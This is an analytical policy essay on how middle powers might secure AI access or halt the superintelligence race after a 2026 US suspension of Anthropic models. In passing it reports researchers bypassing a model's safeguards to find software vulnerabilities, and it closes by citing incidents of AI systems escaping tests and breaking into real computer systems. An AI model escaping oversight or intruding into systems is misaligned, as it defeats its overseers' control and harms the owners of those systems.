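Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that its other models would remain available. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the order made no exception for Britain or any other ally.

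Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models or obtain them through others (Freifeld, Reuters). The immediate cause was a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It had an interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

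#### The legal power

Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the department to tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach certain countries' military intelligence services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these powers against every foreign person, regardless of country.

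Using an AI model over the internet also probably does not count as an export. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software did not. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The department could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude the finished, machine-readable form of a program, even though experts can, with much effort, work out its source code. By the same logic, the possibility of copying a model would not make every conversation with it an export.

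Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his evidence and legal basis (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

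These doubts offer allies little comfort. The models went offline long before a court could rule. A bill in Congress would also give the department explicit power over remote access, so a defeat for the department in court could lead to a stronger law.

#### Restoration and the allies' response

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew all the controls, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day. Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still coordinating with the American government over access for its international partners. According to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reposted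 Axios article, the European Commission was still in talks at the start of July to get Mythos and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

In late June, OpenAI also limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. This suggests that the order was not simply a result of Anthropic's poor relationship with the administration, which had blacklisted the company after it refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

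The practical damage was small. Key (2026) notes in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that Fable 5 had been available for only a few days, so few organisations depended on it. She was more worried about a government cutting off a model after businesses and public services had built it into their systems. She writes that Britain already relies on the United States for its Trident nuclear missiles, but that an AI cut-off could lock it out of a technology completely.

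Politicians saw the same danger. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reported that the order confirmed some of Europe's worst fears about an American "kill switch". The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the order underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called access to AI capabilities essential. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, reported that politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, of Emmanuel Macron's party, and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders were demanding AI sovereignty.

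Governments acted more cautiously than they spoke. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, while the suspension was still in force. An executive at the Canadian AI company Cohere said governments were concluding that they would join Pax Silica, work with the American companies where they could, and "build around what we can't".

The United Arab Emirates' privileged position did not give it a say in the suspension. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, said afterwards that trusted and strategic partners should be part of the process, "rather than having something that gets imposed". Running the models in Abu Dhabi might not have helped, because Lutnick's order also required a licence for transfers within a foreign country.

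### Whether interdependence protects an ally

Supporters of the access view can reply that the order lasted only 18 days because cutting off the world is bad for America. The Straits Times article gives several reasons to expect restraint. Anthropic says 80% of its consumer use is overseas, and many of its staff are foreigners. Europe's payments to the United States for intellectual property have risen fivefold over the past decade. A long ban could also push other countries towards China. The companies lobby for open access too. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced its limited release of GPT-5.6, it objected to making such government approval the long-term default.

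However, there is little evidence that allied pressure ended the suspension. The settlement was between Anthropic and the American government. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique that Amazon had reported, and promised the government early access to future models, faster information about safeguards, and computing power for testing. Allied governments received no comparable promises. Interdependence may have made officials more eager to settle, but it did not stop them from acting in the first place.

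In *The Moonshot*, an essay written days after the order, Leicht (2026) argues that officials were trying to deal with a domestic cybersecurity problem and had not seriously considered the effects on allies. In his account, they chose an export control because it was the strongest tool they could use quickly. This is a serious problem for Forethought's plan. Bargaining power works when decision-makers consider the harm of losing an ally, so it offers much less protection against a hurried decision about something else.

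Foreign users also benefited from Anthropic's inability to separate them from Americans, because American businesses lost access too and wanted it back. If AI companies develop reliable nationality checks, a future order could shut out only foreigners, and the government would face less pressure at home to reverse it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they need controls based on their users' nationality.

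Leicht still calls a mix of leverage, adoption and access deals the "best shot" for middle powers, because it could let them share the benefits of American AI. But he no longer thinks it would work in every scenario. He argues that economic interests do not truly bind an administration that acts on personal loyalty and short-term concerns, so "no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI". He then describes what a joint frontier project would require, without quite recommending one.

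### What a dependable access agreement would contain

A contract with an American AI company would not have helped in June, because the company has to obey its government. The American government would also have to be a party to the agreement. Chatham House recommends written bilateral agreements that set out each side's obligations, guarantee access, protect data and state when either side may suspend them.

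| Problem in June 2026 | Term that would address it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic had to cut off its customers, whatever it had agreed with them | A standing American licence for named foreign institutions and their staff |
| Anthropic had about 90 minutes' notice and no detailed evidence | A minimum notice period, and a right for the ally to see the evidence and respond, in secret if necessary |
| Nobody outside the government knew what would end the suspension | A named decision-maker, published criteria and a deadline for review |
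| The order removed only the newest models | A right to new models at the same time and on the same terms as similar American users |
| American organisations got Mythos 5 back first | Equal treatment when access returns in stages |
| The order also covered transfers within other countries | Explicit permission to keep running a model in a data centre on the ally's territory |

The licence in the first row is more plausible than it sounds. Lutnick's exemption for trusted partners took two weeks to arrive, and a similar document could name a British ministry or a Japanese power company in advance. The ally would have to offer security in return, including well-guarded data centres and strict enforcement against smuggling and theft, because the United States would be reckless to promise the most capable models to a country that could not protect them.

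Notice is harder to guarantee, because no American government is likely to give up the power to stop a model it considers dangerous. Any agreement will therefore contain an exception for emergencies, and the protection would have to come from making that exception hard to abuse. If an emergency order had to apply to American users as well, a ban on foreigners alone would breach the agreement, and officials who issued a wider order would face complaints from their own companies and voters, as they did in June.

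An agreement would also be harder for a later administration to abandon if it had a law behind it. Anthropic has called for a process set by statute that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that until Congress acts, the government can suspend American companies' main products with little notice. Congress would not necessarily favour allies, but with a public law they would at least know what to expect.

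The ally also needs a fallback if the agreement fails. Chatham House suggests keeping money in reserve, negotiating with alternative suppliers in advance and requiring systems that can switch between models. A hospital whose software can move to an open-weight model overnight will lose some quality but keep working. A cyber defence agency may have no equally good substitute, so it should negotiate hardest for guaranteed access.

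Finally, the United States must lose something if it breaks the agreement. The Netherlands could tie exports of chipmaking machines to continued access, and a country that hosts American data centres could do the same with their permits. Most middle powers have much less to withhold, so they have reason to negotiate together. Forethought warns that even the strongest of them will lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead. Its plan therefore adds, at a later stage, a way for allies to disable American data centres and a superintelligence designed to refuse orders to crush those allies.

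## The view that middle powers must build frontier AI of their own

An access agreement works only as long as the American government keeps to it. Supporters of the third view conclude that a middle power is secure only if it has its own frontier model and the machines to run it.

Their case depends on two claims: the best AI systems give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and no country can count on a foreign supplier to share them. If both are true, a state without its own frontier system is at the mercy of whoever has one, and owning one is worth almost any sacrifice. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht writes that nobody contests this logic, but critics, himself included, dispute the two claims because slightly weaker models may be good enough or Washington may be a tolerable supplier. He thinks the evidence for both claims is growing, though, especially since the suspension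 of Fable 5.

Britain's nuclear history supports the case for middle powers building their own frontier AI. In 1946 the US Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first atomic bombs. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and in 1958 the United States agreed to share nuclear technology again. Britain got better terms once it could build the weapons itself. However, an AI model that is five years out of date may be no use against a newer one, whereas a nuclear bomb of the same age still deters an attack.

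### Three aims that share a name

This goal is usually called "sovereign AI", which Chatham House defines as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. That definition covers both a ministry running a downloaded chatbot and a national programme to build superintelligence. A stricter test is whether a state can use and govern its AI without another state's permission. Governments that say they want sovereign AI may have any of three aims in mind, with very different costs.

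The cheapest option is to run existing models on domestic infrastructure. No foreign government can switch off a downloaded open-weight model, but its successor still has to come from abroad. Chatham House warns that relying on DeepSeek's models or Meta's Llama may still be a form of dependence.

A more ambitious aim is to stay a fixed time behind the frontier, for example four months. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a country could try this in two ways. It could do everything the leading companies do, only more slowly, but this would cost almost as much as leading, and the country would never have the best model to sell. Or it could train its own models on the outputs of the leaders' models, which is cheaper but works only while the leaders let outsiders use their best systems.

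Reed suggested in the same interview that Washington might welcome an allied open-weight model as an alternative to Chinese ones. Leicht doubted it, because such a model would make any dangerous capability developed in America available to everyone four months later, and American companies would have only those four months to profit from it.

Matching the frontier is the most expensive aim. The essay *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that middle powers need frontier AI only where falling slightly behind is dangerous, as in national security. Limiting its use in this way would not reduce the cost of training a frontier model, which is the same whether one cyber defence agency uses it or a whole country does. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* adds that if followers stay competitive, the frontier contest matters less to many countries. The case for matching the frontier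 therefore depends on the strength of the argument that trailing models will not be enough.

### Leicht's Moonshot

*The Moonshot* sets out what matching the frontier would require. Leicht expects some readers to treat it as a plan and others as proof that the plan would never work.

He argues that no middle power could build frontier AI alone. Private investors outside the United States could not raise enough money, so governments would have to pay. Only a group of governments could withstand American pressure. The most likely founders of such a group are the European Union, Canada and Australia. Europe has the economy, industry and tax base, but no frontier laboratory and too little compute to train a frontier model. Canada has skilled researchers, and both Canada and Australia could host data centres. Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand might cooperate with the group.

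Leicht would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but he doubts they would reliably join, given their close ties to Washington and need for its protection. Their absence would weaken the coalition, because Britain has talent and a capable government, South Korea makes the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Japan makes chipmaking equipment. Without them, the coalition's main chokepoint would be ASML, so the countries most likely to join are not those with the most bargaining power.

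The coalition would fund a company organised like an existing frontier laboratory and otherwise leave it alone. Each government would appoint one technically knowledgeable official to deal with the company's leaders. To bind the members, Leicht wants them to hand over most of the money, staff and infrastructure at the start, with no way to get them back.

The United States would have a strong incentive to break up the group. Leicht imagines Washington offering Britain huge data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and asks whether anyone could count on Britain to refuse. Money paid in advance makes leaving more expensive, but does not stop a new government from refusing planning permission for a data centre or letting its best researchers go.

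Raising the money in advance would also be difficult. Brookings points out that the EU's long-term budget needs the agreement of every member state, and that opponents would probably challenge any new joint borrowing in court. The EU must also start repaying its pandemic debt in 2028, although it will probably borrow again to do so.

### Two proposals that aim lower

Leicht wants to copy the method that already works, which is to give very well-paid engineers an enormous amount of compute. ECFR's club of middle powers would bet on finding another. ECFR argues that the current approach may soon reach its limits, and that a breakthrough, perhaps from work on robotics, could make frontier AI cheaper. Members would also share compute. Canada, for example, could help pay for Europe's planned AI data centres and use them in return for sharing its own.

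ECFR accepts that a new method would probably still need a great deal of compute. If so, American companies could copy it and apply it on a larger scale. The research is worth funding because it costs relatively little, but governments cannot base their security on a discovery that has not been made.

Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea concentrate on AI for critical and regulated uses, such as power grids, hospitals, railways, ports and defence, instead of trying to match the frontier. Buyers in these fields care who controls the system as well as what it costs, and a regulator may reject a Chinese control system for a power station, however cheap it is. American companies are less dominant in physical and industrial AI than in chatbots and cloud services. China is already strong in those areas, with 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so Brookings advises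 against competing on price.

Governments would create the market by committing a fixed share of their purchasing in advance. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, 200 times the maximum that the EU and its members plan to spend on the AI data centres. Members would get access to shared computers and technology in return for their contributions, and could keep using American or Chinese open-weight models where these were secure.

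Brookings estimates that its proposal would cost "several hundred billion dollars", about as much as the Moonshot. But members of the Brookings project would get useful systems along the way, whereas a Moonshot that stopped halfway would leave its members with ageing chips and a second-rate model. The Brookings proposal is the better investment in most scenarios, but it would offer little protection if a superpower gained a decisive strategic advantage.

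### A budget for matching the frontier

Leicht calls his figure of $500 billion over four years an educated guess. The table builds up a separate estimate from its parts.

| Item | Assumption | Cost over four years |
|---|---|---|
| First set of chips | 3 million, at $55,000 each including buildings and networks | $165bn |
| Second set, for later training runs | The same amount again in the third year | $165bn |
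| Electricity | 2 kilowatts per chip at $80 per megawatt-hour; the first set runs for three years and the second for one | $17bn |
| Staff | 3,000 people at $1.5 million a year | $18bn |
| Overruns | 25% of everything above | $91bn |
| **Total** | | **$456bn** |

The number of chips is Leicht's "very general guess" for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The price per chip comes from the EU's plans for large AI data centres, which it calls "gigafactories". The Commission estimates that each needs at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). Germany's research ministry describes them as sites with more than 100,000 AI processors, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026). That works out at €40,000–50,000 (roughly $47,000–58,000) per processor.

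The second set of chips is for repeated training runs, because keeping up requires more and more compute. The figures for electricity, staff and overruns are illustrative.

The total is close to Leicht's, but it does not independently confirm his figure, because both use the same number of chips. The total is also very sensitive to the price of the chips. If each installed chip cost $110,000, it would be about $870 billion. If the project bought only the first set, it would cost about $245 billion.

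Europe's current plans are much smaller. The gigafactories would receive up to €10 billion in public money, less than 3% of the $456 billion, and the hoped-for private investment would raise the total to only about 8%. Seven sites with 100,000 processors each would together have less than a quarter of the first set of chips.

The members could still afford the project, which would cost $114 billion a year. EU states spent about €343 billion on defence in 2024, according to the European Defence Agency, and Canada and Australia together spent about $63 billion, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The project would take about a quarter of that combined spending, or 18% if Britain, Japan and South Korea joined, and about 0.5% of the three founders' combined economic output. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of America's output a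 year, according to Lawfare.

But $114 billion a year might not be enough to win. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* assumes that an American national project could spend about $230 billion a year on hardware alone. The Stargate project by itself aimed to attract $500 billion within five years, Defense One (2025) reported.

### What Airbus and CERN show

Supporters of joint projects often cite Airbus, the European aircraft maker, and CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Both caught up with American rivals that had started earlier. Airbus began in 1970 and did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. Twelve countries founded CERN in 1954, and only five years later its new accelerator was briefly the most powerful in the world.

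Airbus and CERN also had American help. The first Airbus flew with engines from General Electric, and physicists at Brookhaven, an American laboratory, shared a design idea that made CERN's accelerator possible. A joint AI project would need chips from a country that might see it as a threat.

Their rivals also moved slowly by the standards of AI. Boeing first flew the 737 in 1967 and still sells new versions of it. An accelerator takes years to build, and physicists publish what they learn from it. Even CERN's five years would be slow for a frontier AI project. Leicht expects every six months of delay to add at least $100 billion to the cost of his project, because chips will be harder to get and the leaders further ahead.

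Leicht uses Airbus mainly to show that governments will pay for something they consider strategically vital, and adds that nobody expects a warplane to earn its money back. Brookings uses it to show how to organise a joint project. Airbus was a company with its own capital, clear responsibility for delivery and binding orders from customers. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one party was responsible for. It never produced a European competitor to the big American cloud companies. Airbus is a good example of how to run a joint project, but it does not show that a latecomer can catch up in AI.

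### Objections and replies

Leicht made his estimate in June 2026. At the rate of increase he gives, a project that started in mid-2028, when Brookings expects the first gigafactories to open, would cost at least $900 billion. Leicht also says AI coding agents already do much of the work at frontier laboratories, and the best ones are American. If the project could not use them, its engineers would fall further behind every month.

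Leicht replies that an American company might sell the project access at first, because nobody would take it seriously, and that the project could then build its own agents. Governments can also speed up construction. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that how quickly a data centre gets power matters more to its returns than energy prices or tax breaks, and governments have much control over permits and grid connections. Faster permits and connections could save months, but would not make up for starting years late.

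Dependence on American chips is harder to escape. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* notes that American companies such as Nvidia and AMD dominate chip design, while Taiwan and South Korea make most of the advanced chips. Europe will have 11.7% of world chip production by 2030, against a target of 20%, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability*.

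Leicht's answer is a trade in which the coalition supplies chipmaking equipment only to America and its partners, and in return may buy some of the finished chips. The coalition would need this leverage only until its chips were running. But the budget above includes a second set of chips in the third year, and by then the American government would know whether the project was a serious rival.

Another laboratory at the frontier could also make the race more dangerous by giving the others a new reason to hurry and thieves another place to steal a model. The coalition could offer to stop if the United States and China did, and argue that its experts could check whether they had. This offer would be useful, but governments that had just spent $456 billion on catching up might find it hard to keep. A laboratory that stayed far behind would add little danger, but it would also provide little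 security.

The most serious objection is foreign pressure. The United States could impose tariffs, withhold intelligence or reduce its help for Ukraine, and Leicht says no AI policy can solve that problem. *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht by the blogger guywj, suggests that middle powers start with the cheaper step of pooling their chokepoints to bargain for access to American models, and build a model of their own only if that fails. The blogger admits that ASML has given Europe almost no leverage so far and has mostly attracted more American pressure. A coalition might do better, because it would be harder to threaten than the Netherlands alone.

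America could try to split this coalition too, but its members would find out whether they could stay united before they had spent $500 billion. The drawback is delay, and Leicht estimates that a year of bargaining would add $200 billion to the price of the Moonshot. Bargaining first is still better, because a coalition that cannot agree on a common position has no chance of running a frontier laboratory.

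Leicht himself does not expect the Moonshot to happen. The economist Cristina Caffarra replied fiercely to his later proposal to combine European industry with American AI companies. *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) calls the proposal a recipe for further capture.

### The projects that exist

The gigafactories are the most ambitious joint project with public money, but nobody has started building one. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reported that the Commission had received no bids by 22 October 2026, three weeks before the deadline. The Commission postponed the deadline for the larger sites to 3 December and then to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Bids for the medium-sized sites are due in February 2027. Henna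 Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the delay "very regrettable" and said that member states had asked for more time to arrange finance and contracts, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026).

Much of the public money is also uncertain. Eighteen of the EU's 27 governments have promised about €3 billion in total, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. The Netherlands, home of ASML, said it had no room in its budget. Only €1 billion of the EU's own €5 billion is available now, and the rest depends on a 2028–2034 budget that governments have not agreed. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays these figures, adds that participants doubt whether enough companies want to rent computers to train their own models. Stan (2026),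 in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, points out that the chips will be American in any case.

Europe already has some shared compute. EuroHPC, the joint body that runs the gigafactory tender, had 12 supercomputers in July 2026 and oversaw 19 smaller centres called AI factories. France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025 to attract funding and 30 leading researchers, but ECFR describes it as a search for breakthroughs rather than a laboratory with a model.

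The projects that have produced models are national or private. South Korea subsidises competing groups of companies, and Epoch AI's list of notable models includes four Korean models from the first half of 2026. France's Mistral still develops models, but Brookings says it relies increasingly on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft for money and customers. In Japan, 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, a government-selected project to build models for robots and factories. Noetra expects to have its first major model around the 2028 fiscal year and plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, less than 1% of the number Leicht thinks a frontier project would need.

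## The view that middle powers should jointly stop or control the race

Matching the frontier would cost a coalition of middle powers hundreds of billions of dollars and might still leave it behind. Supporters of the fourth view would instead use the coalition's influence to stop anyone from building superintelligence. A middle power would then not have to catch up with or fear an owner of superintelligence. It would also be safer from developers abroad losing control of their AI, which neither an access agreement nor a national frontier model can prevent.

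### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

Amadori and colleagues set out the most detailed plan in their follow-up paper, *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*. They assume that neither superpower will cooperate at first. Middle powers would sign a binding agreement, accept checks that none of them was working towards superintelligence, and then pressure every country that stayed outside the agreement.

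Members would first put pressure on non-members through trade, by ending exports of AI hardware and software to them and restricting imports of their AI services. Governments have restricted trade in other dangerous technologies in a similar way. For example, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not supply the most dangerous chemicals to non-members.

If a country outside the agreement continued dangerous AI research, the penalties would rise with each breach. Members would tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then declare a broad embargo, and finally cut the country off from their economies altogether. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim the right to defend themselves.

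The agreement would set each red line and its penalty in advance, so that all the members would act at the same time. They would do this partly to protect themselves, because a superpower would have to spread its retaliation among all of them.

These measures would apply only once the signatories had at least 20% of both the world's GDP and its population. Before that, a government could sign without giving anything up or provoking anyone. Amadori and colleagues think this threshold is high enough to put real pressure on a superpower, but low enough to reach without one signing.

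Supporters of this view hope that a growing coalition would eventually change what the superpowers want. China produces about 17% of the world's output. If it joined a coalition that already produced a third, the members would account for about half of the world economy, and the United States, with about a quarter, would be the last large country outside. Each superpower would worry that the other might join first.

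### Who would have to join

Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Britain are the obvious founders because they are rich, democratic and used to working together. The table compares them and some alternatives with the threshold, using rounded International Monetary Fund and United Nations estimates for 2025.

| Members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Agreement in force? |
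|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, EU, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Britain | 30% | 9% | No |
| The same seven and India | 34% | 27% | Yes |
| The same seven with Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan | 34% | 21% | Yes |
| The EU and India alone | 22% | 23% | Yes |

The seven founders have plenty of money but less than half the population they need. If India joined, they would have enough. Without India, they would have to persuade several large developing countries, which have less to gain from an embargo on AI and may see it as another attempt by rich countries to keep a technology from them.

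India would therefore have a very strong bargaining position. Russia had a similar one over the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which could take effect only when it covered 55% of the industrialised countries' emissions. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the protocol could not reach that figure without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. India might ask for at least as much, and Washington could also make India an offer.

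The threshold also measures a coalition's size rather than its power over AI. India would add a huge population but little control over the chip supply chain. The EU and India could bring the agreement into force without Japan or South Korea, which are both important to that supply chain. A superpower would have more to fear from a smaller group that included Japan and South Korea, even if it had less than 20% of the world's population.

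### Starting with Washington and Beijing instead

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement that would start with the two superpowers. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council and would then bring in everyone else. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

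The draft is much more specific about what countries would have to stop. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, the individual calculations chips perform. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. A thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would reach the upper limit in about a month. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times that limit, so the ban would rule out new models on that scale, though people could keep using many existing ones.

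The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because such methods would make the computing limit less and less effective. To enforce the limit, intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers to look for existing chips. Inspectors would then check how the owners used the chips. These rules would also apply to middle powers, so Mistral and the South Korean developers would have to stay below the limit.

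Scher and colleagues start with the superpowers because a pause by only some developers would not last. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but nobody enforced it elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The superpowers would therefore eventually need the middle powers' cooperation, although they might get it through pressure instead of negotiation.

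The drawback for a middle power is that the two countries it has most reason to fear would run the system. Other countries with special leverage over AI could join the council later, but the draft does not guarantee them a seat. The advantage is that both countries capable of winning the race would have agreed to stop.

The two plans could still work together. Amadori and colleagues say their coalition could adopt MIRI's rules on limits and inspections, or another set, and they add a way to push countries into accepting such rules. MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every country if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This argument is much stronger for a coalition that includes the United States, since American companies dominate chip design and cloud computing.

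Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet. They also list its drawbacks, which include giving up America's lead in AI, forgoing some useful technology and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. A government that was not very worried about superintelligence would have little reason to accept these drawbacks.

### When a superpower would want to stop

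Both plans depend on how worried a superpower would have to be before it chose to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* answers this with a simple game. Two states each choose whether to race or to pause and take every precaution. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that its AI escapes control and ruins both countries. A safe win is worth 1 point, and in the harshest version of the game, the loser gets nothing. The cost of losing control, C, is on the same scale, so C = 2 means a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

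Take two equally strong rivals. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, worth 0.5 points. If only one races, the paper's formulas raise its chance of winning to about 82%, with these expected points:

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This is less than 0.5 only if C is above about 1.6. So even when its rival has paused, a state gains by racing unless it thinks losing control would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

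If the rival is already racing, pausing is much harder to justify. The cautious state's chance of winning falls to 18%, and the rival may still cause a catastrophe. Pausing is then the better choice only if C is above about 8.9. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to do whatever it expects the other to do, though both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. An agreement with good inspections would help most in this range, because it would let each government see that the other had stopped.

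The next table gives the same two values under different assumptions, again for equal rivals.

| Assumptions | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes all, and the states are fairly sure what it takes to build ASI | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser still gets 30% of the value of a safe win | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The winner takes all, but the states are less sure what it takes | 0.8 | 2.2 |

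Promises to share the benefits would therefore make a pause easier to reach, if states believed them. Uncertainty would also help, because a state gains less from rushing when speed is less likely to decide who wins.

An unequal race is harder to stop. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning when both sides pause, the follower will join the pause only if C is above about 3.1. That threshold is twice the one for equal rivals, because pausing leaves the follower with little chance of winning. In this game China, as the follower, would be harder to persuade than the United States. The coalition's plan to win over one superpower first may therefore depend on persuading China.

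The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The results depend on the assumed 15% risk. The game has only one round and two players, and according to the paper, more players would probably reduce the chance of a pause. The game also leaves out domestic politics, though a president may care more about the next election than about a distant catastrophe.

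In the game, a pause makes the race safer, but one side still wins. Even a successful moratorium of this kind could therefore leave one superpower dominant over everyone else, including the middle powers. They need the halt to last, or need protections for themselves in whatever follows.

### Whether the coalition could make a difference

The game doesn't include middle powers, but adding a penalty for racing shows roughly what a coalition of them could achieve. Suppose again that the rivals are equal and the winner takes all. If a government thinks a catastrophe would be as bad as a safe win would be good (C = 1), it would race even if its rival had paused. A penalty worth about 7% of a safe win would be enough to make it pause too. If it thinks a catastrophe would be no worse than losing the race (C = 0), the penalty would have to be worth about 20% of a safe win.

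Suppose complete economic isolation cost the United States 5% of its output every year for ten years, or half a year's output in total. This would be enough only if the government valued a safe win at less than about seven years of output in the first case, or two and a half years in the second. A government that expected to dominate the world for good would probably value it at more than either amount.

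Amadori and colleagues largely accept this objection. They write that once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach, even complete economic isolation may not stop it, and more extreme measures may be necessary. They therefore propose acting early, while superintelligence still looks distant and the threat of losing trade matters more. This is right in principle, but it may already be too late to act early if superintelligence is only three to five years away, because governments often take that long to negotiate a treaty.

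The United States could also draw members away one by one, as it might with a joint AI project. Acting together would help once the agreement was in force, but the coalition would be most vulnerable while countries were still signing. Washington could leave the others short of people just by winning over India with a generous offer.

American supply-chain agreements already tie many potential members to Washington. On 15 November 2026 nine countries, including Australia, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration on secure AI supply chains with the United States, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). According to the same report, Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission would probably sign the following week. The declaration was part of Pax Silica, which Norway has also joined, as the Norwegian Government announced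 in *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*.

These governments had good economic reasons to sign, and nothing suggests that Washington designed the declaration to prevent a treaty against superintelligence. But a country that signed both would have promised to help secure America's AI supply chain and also to cut it if America crossed a red line, and few governments could keep both promises.

The claim to self-defence is legally the weakest part of the plan. The United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also act just before an attack, when it has no other choice and no time to deliberate. Research in a data centre, by a country that may not intend to attack anyone, is far from that situation. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously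 condemned the attack.

Amadori and colleagues argue that AI is different because waiting could be fatal. If the leader's advantage can only grow, other states may be unable to defend themselves later. This is a serious moral argument if their forecast is right. But a treaty among middle powers cannot take away the rights of a superpower that never signed it, and both superpowers can veto any Security Council resolution authorising force.

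MIRI's draft also allows force as a last resort. Its Article XII recognises a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The legal case for such operations would be stronger under this treaty, at least against members, because they would have accepted the article in advance.

### What governments have signed

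No government has adopted either plan. The closest thing to a joint position among middle powers is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched at the United Nations on 21 September 2026. The call followed several incidents in which AI systems escaped from tests and broke into real computer systems.

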